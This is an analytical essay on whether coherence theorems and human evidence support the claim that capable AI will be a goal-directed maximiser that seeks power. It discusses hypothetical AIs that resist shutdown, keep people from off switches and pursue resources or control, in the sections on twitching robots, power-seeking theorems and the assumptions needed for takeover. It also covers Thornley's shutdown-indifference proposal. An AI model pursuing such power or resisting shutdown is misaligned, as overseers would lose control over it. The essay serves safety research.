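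Ngo and Yudkowsky found it harder to agree on a new test. Ngo suggested giving people at the tenth percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month and comparing their answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learnt from textbooks, and thought it would be fairer to train the people on something like a thousand online arguments about inflation. He also regarded well-reviewed scientific papers as weak evidence of scientific ability. Ngo found that view reasonable but pointed out that it made it harder to find tests on which their predictions would differ.

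Asking for more evidence from Yudkowsky than from Ngo is partly justified, because Yudkowsky claimed more. Moving from even odds to 95 per cent confidence requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 19 to 1, while staying near even odds requires hardly any. An optimist who moves from even odds to 95 per cent confidence that advanced AI will be safe needs the same ratio, and a lack of successful predictions by the pessimists would not supply it.

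## What the theorems about rational choice prove

Yudkowsky also has a reason for confidence that does not depend on forecasts. In an earlier conversation with Ngo, he said that utility has "a dozen mathematical spotlights pointing at it". He meant a group of results, often called coherence theorems, which he takes to show that an agent either behaves as though it were maximising expected utility or wastes things it wants. If he is right, the theorems prove much of the first step in the strong claim, from capability to coherence.

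Nobody in this debate disputes the proofs. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that an agent can be perfectly coherent without pursuing anything people would recognise as a goal. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) argues that none of the theorems shows incoherent agents to be wasteful.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known result comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any option that leads to outcomes with known probabilities. The theorem has four axioms:

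- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, provided that it gets the same third thing otherwise.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse. No prize is so good, and no disaster so bad, that its probability stops mattering.

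An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that, for any lotteries X and Y,

the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when Σ p(*o* | X) × u(*o*) ≥ Σ p(*o* | Y) × u(*o*).

The utilities come from the preferences. Suppose someone likes going to a concert best, seeing a film second and staying at home least. The concert gets a utility of 1 and staying at home gets 0. By continuity, she finds some gamble between the concert and staying at home exactly as good as seeing the film for sure. If that gamble gives her a 70 per cent chance of the concert, the film has a utility of 0.7.

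If we now offer her an even chance of the film or home, independence allows us to replace the film with the gamble she likes equally well. The offer then becomes a 35 per cent chance of the concert, so she must prefer a 40 per cent chance. Comparing the expected utilities, 0.35 and 0.40, gives the same answer.

This is a representation theorem, which means it gives a way to describe preferences that already have a certain structure. The agent doesn't need to calculate anything. Shah thinks of the utility function as a compact record of choices. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs to compare, but ten numbers are enough to determine the agent's preferences over all of them, and over the infinitely many lotteries on those outcomes. "Maximise expected utility" is therefore odd advice, because someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms already does it, and someone whose preferences violate them has no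 utility function to maximise.

The axioms don't restrict what the outcomes can be. The theorem also doesn't show that violating an axiom carries a penalty, which would require a separate argument.

### A money pump with a one-dollar fee

The usual argument is the money pump, like the one that cost the tea drinker three pennies. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives a version in which someone prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. Suppose she has an apple and will pay a dollar for each swap to a fruit she prefers. She trades the apple for a quince, the quince for a pear and the pear for an apple, and is back where she started with three dollars less. If she also likes having fruit and could have bought some with the money, she has given up that fruit and got nothing in return.

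The example is persuasive, but it assumes that she meets a trader who knows her preferences and that she considers each swap separately. Someone who saw all three offers coming might refuse the first. Philosophers have therefore looked for money pumps that work even when the victim knows every offer in advance, but these require further premises about how she plans. Experiments are needed to find out whether anyone actually exploits people in this way.

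### Why coherence allows any behaviour

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Katja Grace, 2021) describes a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but no one would say that the airline had money-pumped her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris. The fruit trader might likewise have paid her three dollars for something she wanted, such as the enjoyment of swapping or that exact sequence of fruit.

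Shah generalises this excuse to every possible agent. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the agent's next action, and define

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would in fact do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

A utility function can give an agent 1 at every step, whatever the agent does. No other behaviour could score higher over the same number of steps, so a robot that twitches on the floor perfectly maximises this function.

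A researcher who had co-written a paper with a similar construction pointed out that this one needs a small repair. Suppose the robot's owner will scrap it after three steps. The robot earns 3 by twitching as usual. If it spent its second step blocking the owner and then twitched as usual for ten more steps, it would earn 11, so its usual behaviour would no longer be optimal. The function fits any agent if it is changed to give no reward at any step after the agent first departs from its usual behaviour.

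Shah's other examples include a system that always takes the option labeled "A". Nobody can pump money out of it, and it is hard to see what exploiting it would mean. It might also be intelligent in one sense, since it could contain an excellent model of the world that had no effect on its actions. Shah agrees that nobody would build this system, but that is an empirical fact about builders, and a theorem about preferences doesn't establish it.

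The critical difference is between a system that cares about something and one that can only be described as if it did. A powerful agent that really tried to maximise its lifetime number of twitches could be dangerous, because it would have reason to secure spare parts and keep people away from its off switch. A motor wired to a random number generator will do neither, even though a utility function also describes its behaviour perfectly.

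Shah gives another argument that the theorem contributes little, using a hypothetical universe without chance, in which an AI can predict everything exactly. If advanced AI is dangerous in our universe, it should be dangerous there too. But the AI there doesn't need probabilities, so the axioms about lotteries hardly matter, and the main remaining requirement is a transitive ranking of outcomes. It would be very surprising if the danger followed from transitivity alone.

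Shah later conceded that if an observer knows what an agent would do in every situation, including ones that never arise, then the claim that it maximises expected utility does have content. The observer could, for instance, check the agent's choices between many lotteries against the independence axiom. Shah thought his main conclusion survived, since coherence still doesn't imply danger without further assumptions about the world or the agent's utilities.

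### The agent that refuses money out of honour

In a discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that agents lose money unless they give quantitative weights to possible paths through time. Ngo asked about an agent that turns down money because of a high-level concept such as honour. Yudkowsky replied that honour might help to steer the agent through time towards a destination.

Ngo objected that people often follow concepts such as honour without thinking about where they lead, but he had misunderstood the claim. Yudkowsky meant that an outside observer could see honour as steering the agent somewhere, and it had not occurred to him to expect the agent to see this itself. He also doubted that an instinct against killing, Ngo's other example, was common to all cultures. He said, from memory, that 40 per cent of men among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, died in fights within the tribe.

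Yudkowsky's answer is partly convincing. An honest trader attracts customers, so a person who turns down a bribe may be following a rule that makes her richer over her lifetime. But suppose she also refuses when nobody will ever find out and she will lose everything by refusing. Perhaps her honour was useful on average and is failing her in this case, or perhaps she cares about not being a person who takes bribes. Both explanations are compatible with coherence, but they imply different behaviour from a much more capable version of her. If she values honour only as a means to wealth, she will drop it when she finds a better means, whereas if she values it for itself, she will become better at keeping her word.

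The theorem cannot settle which kind of agent she is. Yudkowsky has other grounds for expecting AIs not to be honourable. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Soares, argues that AIs will probably work very differently from humans and so are unlikely to have a human-style sense of honour. It adds that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep a promise, because nobody could punish it for breaking one. These arguments may be good, but they are about how AIs come to have motives and what power they will have.

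A defender of the coherence argument reasoned similarly in a recent reply to Shah. The defender argued that most training rewards a system for later outcomes, so strategies that go round in circles score poorly, and training would remove strange preferences for circular histories. The defender thought evolution explains in the same way why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires.

Another commenter answered that the argument has two parts. The first is to show that outcomes are what the agent cares about, and only if they are does great competence lead to a dangerous pursuit of resources. The commenter thought that training AIs on outcomes was a reasonable argument for the first part, and expected powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. That expectation is still a prediction about what training produces, so observation could support or undermine it.

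### A pressure towards coherence

Grace gives the fullest answer to Shah. She accepts that any behaviour is logically compatible with coherence, but thinks that probability is what matters, because a fact about agents can make some behaviour much more likely without making any impossible.

She also distinguishes between looking coherent and being coherent. Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes, when an ordinary membership cost $5. An observer could always say that the program wanted this exact sequence. But suppose it actually likes gym access, better memberships and saving money, and weighs these differently in each comparison. Then it is wasting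 money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

Grace uses an example to show how systems that behave identically can differ in their internal preferences. Two cars are parked with a couple in each. One couple is happy sitting there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, so neither will let the car move. Neither car is moving, but the second is more likely to drive away.

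According to Grace, pressure towards coherence can come from the agent itself, from the people or processes that produce it, or from competition with more coherent agents. She expects agents that become more coherent to stay similar to how they started, but with less internal conflict. A creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate such as twelve. It is unlikely to develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of red and blue balls. More coherent agents should also waste less effort, much as a company gets further under one chief executive than under three who take turns and disagree about everything. For these reasons, Grace thinks becoming more coherent usually makes an agent more goal-directed.

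Grace's argument partly answers Shah. The twitching robot shows only that a coherent agent *can* be aimless, and Grace gives reasons to think that few processes would produce such an agent. But her argument depends on where the agent starts. She expects AIs that have anything like preferences to begin by caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks. If reformed agents resemble their earlier selves, a system that began by caring mostly about its own conduct should become more consistent in its conduct. The pressure would make it keep its promises more reliably, but might never make it pursue outcomes.

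Grace does not know how strong the pressure is. Hundreds of thousands of years of it have not made people coherent, although she notes that computers have sometimes quickly done what took evolution a very long time. AI Impacts lists conditions that would have to hold for the risk of loss to make an agent change itself. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence, and the likely loss must be large enough to make the incoherence a priority. The agent must then want to become coherent, rather than conclude that losing money is fine because each exchange along the way was good. It must also be able to alter its own preferences. The agent's makers could do some of this for it, but they would mainly want its preferences to match their own.

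### Thornley's objection

Grace assumes that incoherent agents lose things they value. Thornley examined the results people cite for this claim and found that none establishes it.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | Any connection with losses |
| Savage's theorem | A similar equivalence, with the agent's probabilities also derived from its preferences | Any connection with losses |
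| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Another equivalence of this type | Any connection with losses |
| Dutch book arguments | People whose degrees of belief violate the rules of probability can end up accepting bets that guarantee a loss | Any limit on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any limit on preferences, or connection with losses |
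| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under probabilities that rule out no circumstance | Any reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem presupposes |

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. The complete class theorem comes closest to what Yudkowsky needs, because it connects expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies. But it applies only to agents that already satisfy two of the four axioms. Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility from the assumption that an agent has no vulnerabilities and overlooked the completeness axiom.

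An agent that always has to choose something can still violate completeness, because choosing an option doesn't require preferring it. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollars is indifferent, and would prefer either pot if it held one more dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may also prefer neither, but adding a dollar to the egg might not change that. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap violates completeness, so no utility function represents its preferences.

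### The trade from A to B to A-minus

Let A be the egg, B the album, and A-minus the egg less one dollar. The owner prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either A or A-minus. She starts with the egg.

Suppose a woman owns an egg, and a trader offers her an album for it. She doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so she may accept. The trader then offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg less a dollar, so she may accept again. She now has the egg but is a dollar poorer than if she had refused both trades, and neither trade went against her preferences.

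The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this form as an argument for completeness in 1997. However, the owner's preferences never compel her to make the losing trades. Thornley proposes that she follow the rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up the egg, she refuses the egg less a dollar and keeps the album. She didn't prefer the egg less a dollar to the album, so refusing it leaves her no worse off by her own preferences.

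Thornley also argues that the rule never forces such an agent to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what trades are coming and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the rule made the owner refuse A-minus and take something she liked even less. By transitivity, that thing would also be worse than A. Both results of the first trade would then be worse than keeping A, and she would have foreseen this and refused it.

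The proof is sound on its assumptions, but Thornley's rule is not quite a complete defence. Suppose the trader first offers her the album in exchange for the egg, then offers the egg plus a dollar in exchange for the album. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, had earlier suggested that agents with gaps in their preferences should trade only for something they strictly prefer. Thornley points out that she would then keep the plain egg when she could have had the egg and a dollar. But his own rule, as worded, doesn't clearly prevent this. If she declines the first trade, she ends up with the egg without having turned down anything better. To be safe, she should compare whole plans in advance, discard any whose result is worse than another's, then pick one of the rest and stick to it. This also avoids the loss without giving her complete preferences, so Thornley's main point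 stands.

The rule does have a side effect that supports Yudkowsky's argument. After giving up the egg, the owner behaves as if she preferred the album to the egg less a dollar. The more options she turns down, the more of her later choices the rule determines, and an observer who saw only her trades might find a utility function that fits them. An agent with gaps in its preferences could therefore come to resemble a maximiser in practice, though which maximiser would depend on what it happened to choose early on.

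In 2024 Thornley proposed deliberately building AIs with gaps in their preferences, so that they would have no preference between shutting down sooner and shutting down later. Such an AI would have no reason to give up even a little to delay shutdown. If capability forced preferences to become complete, the proposal could not work for very capable systems.

### Whether agents have to fill the gaps

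Some of Thornley's readers thought he had attacked a claim that nobody makes. One commenter objected that the theorems are obviously about coherence, and that by Thornley's reasoning there are no impossibility theorems about voting either, since their assumptions might not hold. The commenter also pointed out that a powerful AI could violate an axiom in one trivial case that never comes up. It would then have no utility function, strictly speaking, but it would be just as dangerous.

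Thornley replied that he was rejecting a weaker claim, that any agent without a utility function will pursue a dominated strategy in at least some situation. He is right that no theorem he lists supports even this. But the commenter's second point is fair, because the strong claim requires only that an AI should *approximate* a maximiser. The commenter then asked for a realistic example of a highly intelligent and useful system with incomplete preferences. Such an example would help Thornley, but his argument doesn't need one, because he claims only that the theorems don't exclude such systems.

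The philosopher Johan Gustafsson tried to supply the missing argument in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). By Thornley's account, he begins with an agent who trades A for B and then B for A-minus. Gustafsson argues that ending with A-minus when A was available is irrational, so at least one of the two trades must have been irrational. He rules out the second, because by then A is no longer available and the agent doesn't prefer B to A-minus, and concludes that the first trade was the mistake. From this he derives a general requirement to take A whenever the alternative is a later choice between A-minus and B, and he uses it to build a pump in which the agent's preferences compel every losing step.

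This argument depends on a premise that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. On this premise, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, so options it has already lost are irrelevant. The premise has some appeal, since an agent that ignored the past would not make the mistake of finishing a bad film because it had paid for the ticket. But someone who carries out a plan because she made it is not obviously irrational, and Thornley's rule works by having the agent take account of what it turned down.

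If one accepts separability, Gustafsson closes the gap that Thornley found, but only for claims about what rationality requires. Yudkowsky's forecast needs a premise about what advanced AIs will do, namely that their choices won't depend on options they have already lost. Any AI that follows Thornley's rule is a counterexample to that premise. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so any doubt about completeness is a reason to doubt those arguments too. Even if he is right about all four axioms, Shah's objection still stands, because the twitching robot satisfies every one of them.

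An agent with incomplete preferences is in some ways like a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that such a committee has an incentive to give up some of its vetoes.

Suppose a committee of two will receive one of two offers with equal probability. One offer gives the first member a utility of 3 and the second a utility of −1, and the other offer does the reverse. If each member vetoes the offer that is bad for them, the committee refuses either offer and each member gets 0. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1. The agreement is better for both, and a committee that makes enough such agreements starts to act as though it had a single utility function.

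This is the best reply to Thornley for Yudkowsky's purposes because it provides a mechanism. The agent with gaps may never suffer a certain loss, but it turns down gains, which is what Yudkowsky had told Ngo to look for in agents that seem to defy expected utility. The argument applies only if the system resembles such a committee, has reasonable estimates of what offers are coming, and can bind itself. Such a system has some reason to fill its gaps. But the argument doesn't show that training will produce one, and the members' utility functions could be about anything, so Shah's objection still applies.

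In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* (2023), Adam Bales examines the whole argument that an AI at least as cognitively capable as humans will avoid exploitation, and will therefore act as if maximising expected utility. He concludes that the argument fails, but that studying how it fails is useful to people who want to model such systems. He also notes that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced than this simple argument. His discussion of modelling covers what goals, if any, an AI would develop. This seems to be the right question, because even a complete proof that an AI would be coherent would not show what its goals would be.

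### From goals to power

The last step in the strong claim is that an agent with goals will pursue resources and control. Separate formal results address this step, and each depends on an assumption about what the agent's goals are like.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the best-known of these results in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple case, an agent can go left to a single final state or right to a junction that leads to three others. Each final state's value is drawn at random from the same distribution. All four are then equally likely to be the best, and three of them lie to the right, so an agent that cares enough about the long run goes right with a probability of three-quarters. It usually goes right because most goals are easier to satisfy with more options open, not because it values the junction itself.

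This result does not assume that resources are valuable, which is a considerable strength. But it concerns goals drawn at random from a distribution, and nobody trains an AI that way. Turner argued that we can still learn a great deal from the theorems about the pressures on an optimising agent. Other distributions still tend to favour some final states, but we can't say which without knowing the distribution.

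As in Shah's problem with histories, it also matters whether values belong to final states or to whole histories. Suppose an agent that goes left in the example can then make any one of three gestures. If only final states have values, it still goes right three times in four. But if every complete history has its own random value, including histories that differ only in a gesture, there are three histories on each side and the agent goes right only half the time.

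In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also supposes that an agent's desires are random and asks what instrumental rationality then favours. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He doesn't find a general bias towards the other means that the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed, such as acquiring resources. Gallow concludes that the biases he finds at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe.

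Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, reaches a more mixed conclusion in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He thinks there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of final goals. But one often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. A large fortune and a seat in government are both forms of power, and which is greater depends on the goal. The idea is therefore less useful for prediction than its supporters hope, except for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. That exception matters because it covers the superintelligence Yudkowsky has in mind, but somebody would first have to show that an AI will be in that position.

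### The bridging assumptions that remain

To get from these results to the strong claim, one still has to assume the following:

- The AI has preferences in a sense that matters. Something inside it consistently guides its actions, and its utility function is more than an observer's summary of what it did.
- Its preferences are complete enough, or training and self-correction will fill most of the gaps. It does not protect itself from losses with a rule like Thornley's and leave the gaps open.
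- The pressure towards coherence is strong enough to act on real systems before they become dangerous.
- What remains of its incoherence is harmless to the argument, so that an agent which only approximates a maximiser behaves like one where it counts.
- It cares mainly about the state of the world after it has acted. Preferences about its own conduct, such as keeping its word or obeying an order to stop, are absent or too weak to restrain it.
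- Its goals are of a kind that more resources and control would serve, and they don't include enough concern for people to prevent harm.
- It has a realistic chance of taking that control, at a cost and a risk that its own goals make acceptable.

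## What human achievements and institutions show

None of those assumptions follows from a theorem, so support for them has to come from existing agents. The most capable agents observed so far are humans.

Yudkowsky's main example is the Apollo programme. The people behind it had brains that evolved for life on the savannah, where being good at orbital mechanics gave no reproductive advantage. A brain that contained only tricks for savannah life could not have managed the Moon landing, so the human brain must also contain something that works on problems very unlike the ones that shaped it. Yudkowsky thinks this is the ability to predict the results of actions and choose between them accordingly.

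In an earlier conversation with Ngo, he explained why a search process would find such an ability. A hard problem contains many smaller ones, and an easy way to solve them all is to use overlapping patterns. Many kinds of search would find the shared pattern before finding a separate solution to each small problem. His explanation doesn't involve genes or neurons, so if it is right, it should also apply to training an AI.

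When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed this, Ngo objected that evolution had fitted human planning to a different environment. He thought people remain consequentialists in a new environment only because they can reflect on how they plan, or because the two environments are very similar. Yudkowsky replied that reflection doesn't help unless the underlying pattern already carries over, and he thinks the pattern is simple enough to carry over without reflection or similar environments. The Moon landing doesn't settle the disagreement, because NASA's engineers constantly reflected on their own planning in design reviews and test procedures, so it fits both explanations.

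Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require people to be perfect, so it allows for their frequent bad planning and for the many choices that violate the axioms in experiments. He told Ngo that people steer the future, to the extent that they do, because some of what goes on inside them resembles consequentialism. He compared objecting that the resemblance is imperfect to saying that people can't be learning from evidence because they aren't perfect Bayesian reasoners. A person's beliefs can be accurate because her reasoning partly resembles correct updating, even though she makes mistakes.

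This is a fair answer, but if a partial resemblance was enough to reach the Moon, the landing gives no reason to expect more than a partial resemblance in an agent that can do such things. The people who ran Apollo also kept promises, obeyed orders and went home to their families. The strong claim requires the resemblance to increase with capability until little else restrains the agent, and an achievement at one level of capability can't show that increase.

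Familiar facts about institutions can be even harder to use as evidence. Ngo suggested that something like deontology, in the sense of following rules without working out the results, is a fairly natural way for minds to operate. Yudkowsky's first thought was that bureaucracies and books of regulations would then be far more efficient than they are. A reader who basically agreed with Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from the same fact, suggesting that if people were naturally consequentialist, officials would treat rules as helpful guidelines and bureaucracies would work much better. The inefficiency of bureaucracies supports neither view until someone says how inefficient they should be under each.

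### The window tax

One of Yudkowsky's everyday predictions is that people look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making money. This is specific enough to check. A tax on a visible feature of a house closely resembles such a regulation, because it costs people money and they can change the house to avoid it.

England taxed houses by their windows from 1696 to 1851. Under the rates Parliament set in 1747, houses with nine windows or fewer were exempt. The rate was sixpence per window for houses with 10 to 14 windows, ninepence for those with 15 to 19, and a shilling (12 pence) for those with 20 or more. It applied to every window in the house, so a tenth window cost the owner 60 pence, or five shillings, a year, when the average annual income was a little under £20. Owners who wanted to avoid tax should have stopped at 9, 14 or 19 windows.

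*The Window Tax* (Oates and Schwab, 2015) uses local tax records for 496 houses from 1747 to 1757, most of them in the Shropshire market town of Ludlow. It also uses records for 170 houses in Wiltshire and Hampshire from 1761 to 1765, after Parliament had extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows.

| Threshold | Two windows below | One window below | At the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
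| 10 windows, 1747–57 | 4.2% of houses | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| 15 windows, 1747–57 | 6.0% | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| 20 windows, 1747–57 | 3.4% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| 8 windows, 1761–65 | 5.1% | 27.4% | 2.9% |

The bunching shifted to a different number of windows when the law changed. Only 3.0 per cent of the houses in the earlier sample had seven windows. The two samples come from different counties, which weakens the comparison, but the historian Dorothy George noted that when Parliament extended the tax to houses with seven windows in 1766, the number of houses in England and Wales with exactly seven fell by nearly two-thirds.

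Some of the bunching may have existed only in the records. Owners boarded up windows until the collector had gone, or stored a few sacks of grain in a room to pass it off as business premises. To stop this, the 1747 law fined owners 20 shillings for each window they reopened without notice. Oates and Schwab mention a similar pattern among French conscripts, too many of whom were recorded as just under the army's minimum height, probably because of corruption. Falsifying a record is also a way to evade a rule, so Yudkowsky's prediction holds whether the bunching was real or only recorded.

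It is much less clear that the success favours expected utility theory over its rivals. A householder needs only to notice that nine windows and no tax are better than ten windows and a five-shilling bill to stop at nine. She doesn't need a stable utility function over everything else she might want. *Reasoning about agents*, an essay on explanation in social science, describes a rival hypothesis of this type, in which a good deal of social behaviour can be explained without the mathematics of utility, by people who have purposes, gather information about their options, and compare them. These people may also consider whether an action is fair, and sometimes accept a worse result for that reason.

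Imitation could produce the same bunching. In 1848 the president of the Carpenters' Society in London told Parliament that nearly every householder on Compton Street in Soho had hired him to reduce the number of windows. A few may have done the sums and the rest copied their neighbours.

A strict maximiser might differ from the others on one detail in the records. Oates and Schwab simulated 1,000 households that each chose the number of windows with the greatest benefit after tax. None chose 10, 11, 15 or 16, because anyone willing to pay the jump in tax for the tenth window would want several more. In the real records, about 21 houses had exactly ten windows and about eight had fifteen. Maximisation could still be defended on the grounds that an old house has the windows it was built with, and that light in a particular room may be worth five shillings a year. That may well be true, but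 it adds an assumption that can be adjusted to fit the records. The simulation matched the average number of windows and came close on the share of houses with nine, but Oates and Schwab had chosen its settings to fit those records. They wanted to estimate the harm the tax did, and were not testing whether people maximise.

### Markets without clever traders

People usually buy less of something when its price rises, and economists generally explain this by saying that each buyer maximises utility. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that buyers who choose at random would also buy less of it on average.

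Suppose a thousand households each have £12 for bread and coffee, and each spends a random amount between £0 and £12 on coffee. On average they spend £6 on it. If coffee costs £1 a unit, the average household buys six units, and if the price doubles it buys three. One household might spend £2 on coffee before the rise and £10 after it, and so buy more at the higher price. Across a thousand households, these random differences largely cancel out. Tubaro (2009) explains in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* that Becker's result holds reliably for the market but not for each person in it. The pattern arises because a higher price leaves fewer ways to buy a lot of coffee.

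People choosing at random would also own fewer windows under a window tax, but they would have no reason to stop at nine rather than eight. The bunching at nine windows in Ludlow is therefore strong evidence that people were not choosing at random, which a drop in the number of windows alone would not have been.

In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder built a market of traders that chose at random, which they called zero-intelligence traders. Ladley (2012) describes the design in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. The twelve traders were buyers, each with a private value for every unit they could buy, or sellers, each with a private cost. Buyers could bid and sellers could make offers at any time, and a trade took place whenever a bid met an offer. Graduate business students traded in some of the markets. In the others, the traders were programs that named prices at random between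 1 and 200 and did not learn. Some programs could name any price, while others could not name one at which they would lose money.

Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, which is traders' total gains as a share of the most they could have made together. Efficiency was close to 99 per cent both for the students and for the programs that could not trade at a loss. The unrestricted programs reached no more than about 90 per cent, and their prices did not settle.

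Refusing losses is not enough to produce such a high score. In Tubaro's example, buyers will pay at most 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 for a unit, and sellers will accept no less than 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The total gain is highest when the three buyers willing to pay the most trade with the three sellers willing to accept the least, giving (10 + 8 + 6) − (1 + 3 + 5) = 15. If the buyer at 10 instead trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, nobody loses money but the total gain is only 5. The auction's rules usually prevent this by giving priority to the highest bid and the lowest offer, and buyers with high values tend to bid more even when they bid at random.

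Knowing that a market is 99 per cent efficient is not enough to tell whether business students or random programs are trading in it. Random behaviour can also account for data from a real market. Ladley reports that a 2005 model by Doyne Farmer and colleagues, in which orders arrive at random, explained 96 per cent of the variance in the gap between the best bid and the best offer on the London Stock Exchange. When Gode and Sunder used their programs to repeat an experiment on price controls, five of the seven effects that researchers had attributed to people changing their strategies still appeared, although the programs had no strategies.

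Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that the 1993 result has serious limits. When supply and demand are asymmetric, average prices can miss the equilibrium (the price at which supply equals demand) by a predictable amount. Suppose there are more sellers than buyers, every seller has a cost of 100 and every buyer a value of 200. Competition between sellers should push the price down to 100. Sellers who name random prices between 100 and 200 do not compete this way, so the average price stays well above 100. When Cliff and Bruten gave the programs a simple learning rule that adjusted their profit margins, prices came much closer to those of human traders.

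Gjerstad and Shachat argue in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that prices didn't really converge even in Gode and Sunder's own markets. The typical spread of prices (the median standard deviation) was 8.53 with the random programs and 1.70 with people. The range of possible prices narrowed during each trading period as the traders with the most to gain left, then widened again at the start of the next. A replication in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* also found that the original results depend crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the market's rules.

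Gjerstad and Shachat's more important objection is to the ban on losses, which Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint and treated as part of the market. A real market cannot stop a buyer from paying more than she thinks a thing is worth unless its organisers ask her for that value and confiscate any extra money she has brought. A trader who never accepts a loss is therefore showing a little rationality of her own. Tubaro agrees, but adds that traders who only avoid losses are still far from maximising anything, since they accept a small gain as readily as a large one.

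Yudkowsky could reasonably claim this as support. The programs with a trace of purpose did better than those without, as one would expect if a partial resemblance improves performance. But the auction produced the rest of their success, and that part isn't evidence about the traders. Sunder (2023) has since put the general position more cautiously in *The importance of structural rationality*, writing that some important market outcomes don't depend much on how intelligent the traders are, while others do. Inferring a type of agent from a market's success therefore requires knowing which kind of outcome it is.

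Individual success can mislead in the same way. *Market-Based Systems*, a set of lectures (Cliff, 2008), describes a Santa Fe Institute tournament with more than 30 trading programs. The winner spent most of its time waiting until the best bid and offer were close together, the price was unusually good or time was running out, and then took the deal if it was profitable enough. It beat programs that explicitly optimised and programs that learned, but it relied on the others to find a sensible price and did badly against copies of itself. Yudkowsky's argument is about agents that succeed across many unfamiliar problems, which this program would not do. A defender of the strong claim can therefore fairly set aside narrow successes like this one, but that reason does not apply to Apollo, which was far from narrow.

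### Who went to the Moon

No single brain planned the Moon landing, although Yudkowsky treats it as the work of human brains. Hundreds of thousands of people worked on Apollo, and most of them understood only a small part of it. An organisation that lets its members criticise a bad plan can also choose better than most of them would alone. In 1961 many senior engineers wanted to land the whole spacecraft on the Moon or to assemble it in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, a NASA engineer, campaigned for sending down a small separate lander from lunar orbit, and NASA adopted the idea in 1962.

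These engineers also started with calculus, Newton's mechanics, metallurgy and decades of rocket research. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that this kind of inheritance, much more than individual intelligence, explains what humans can do. People are unusually good at copying others and choose whom to copy by signs such as skill and prestige. Small improvements therefore accumulate over generations until a group has techniques that none of its members could have invented.

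Henrich supports this with cases of European explorers who starved or fell ill in places where local people lived comfortably. The explorers were intelligent and highly motivated, but they lacked the local knowledge. In another of his examples, people in the Amazon spend several days removing cyanide from bitter manioc, a root crop. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a cook who judged each step by its visible results might well skip the rest and slowly poison her family over years. Following the custom is safer in this case than choosing by predicted results.

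If Henrich is right, the ability that helped humans survive on the savannah and later reach the Moon may have been mainly an ability to learn from other people. Ngo's account of the gap between humans and chimpanzees also gave culture a large role. In that case, Apollo would be evidence about a process involving millions of people over many centuries, and much less about the structure of any one mind.

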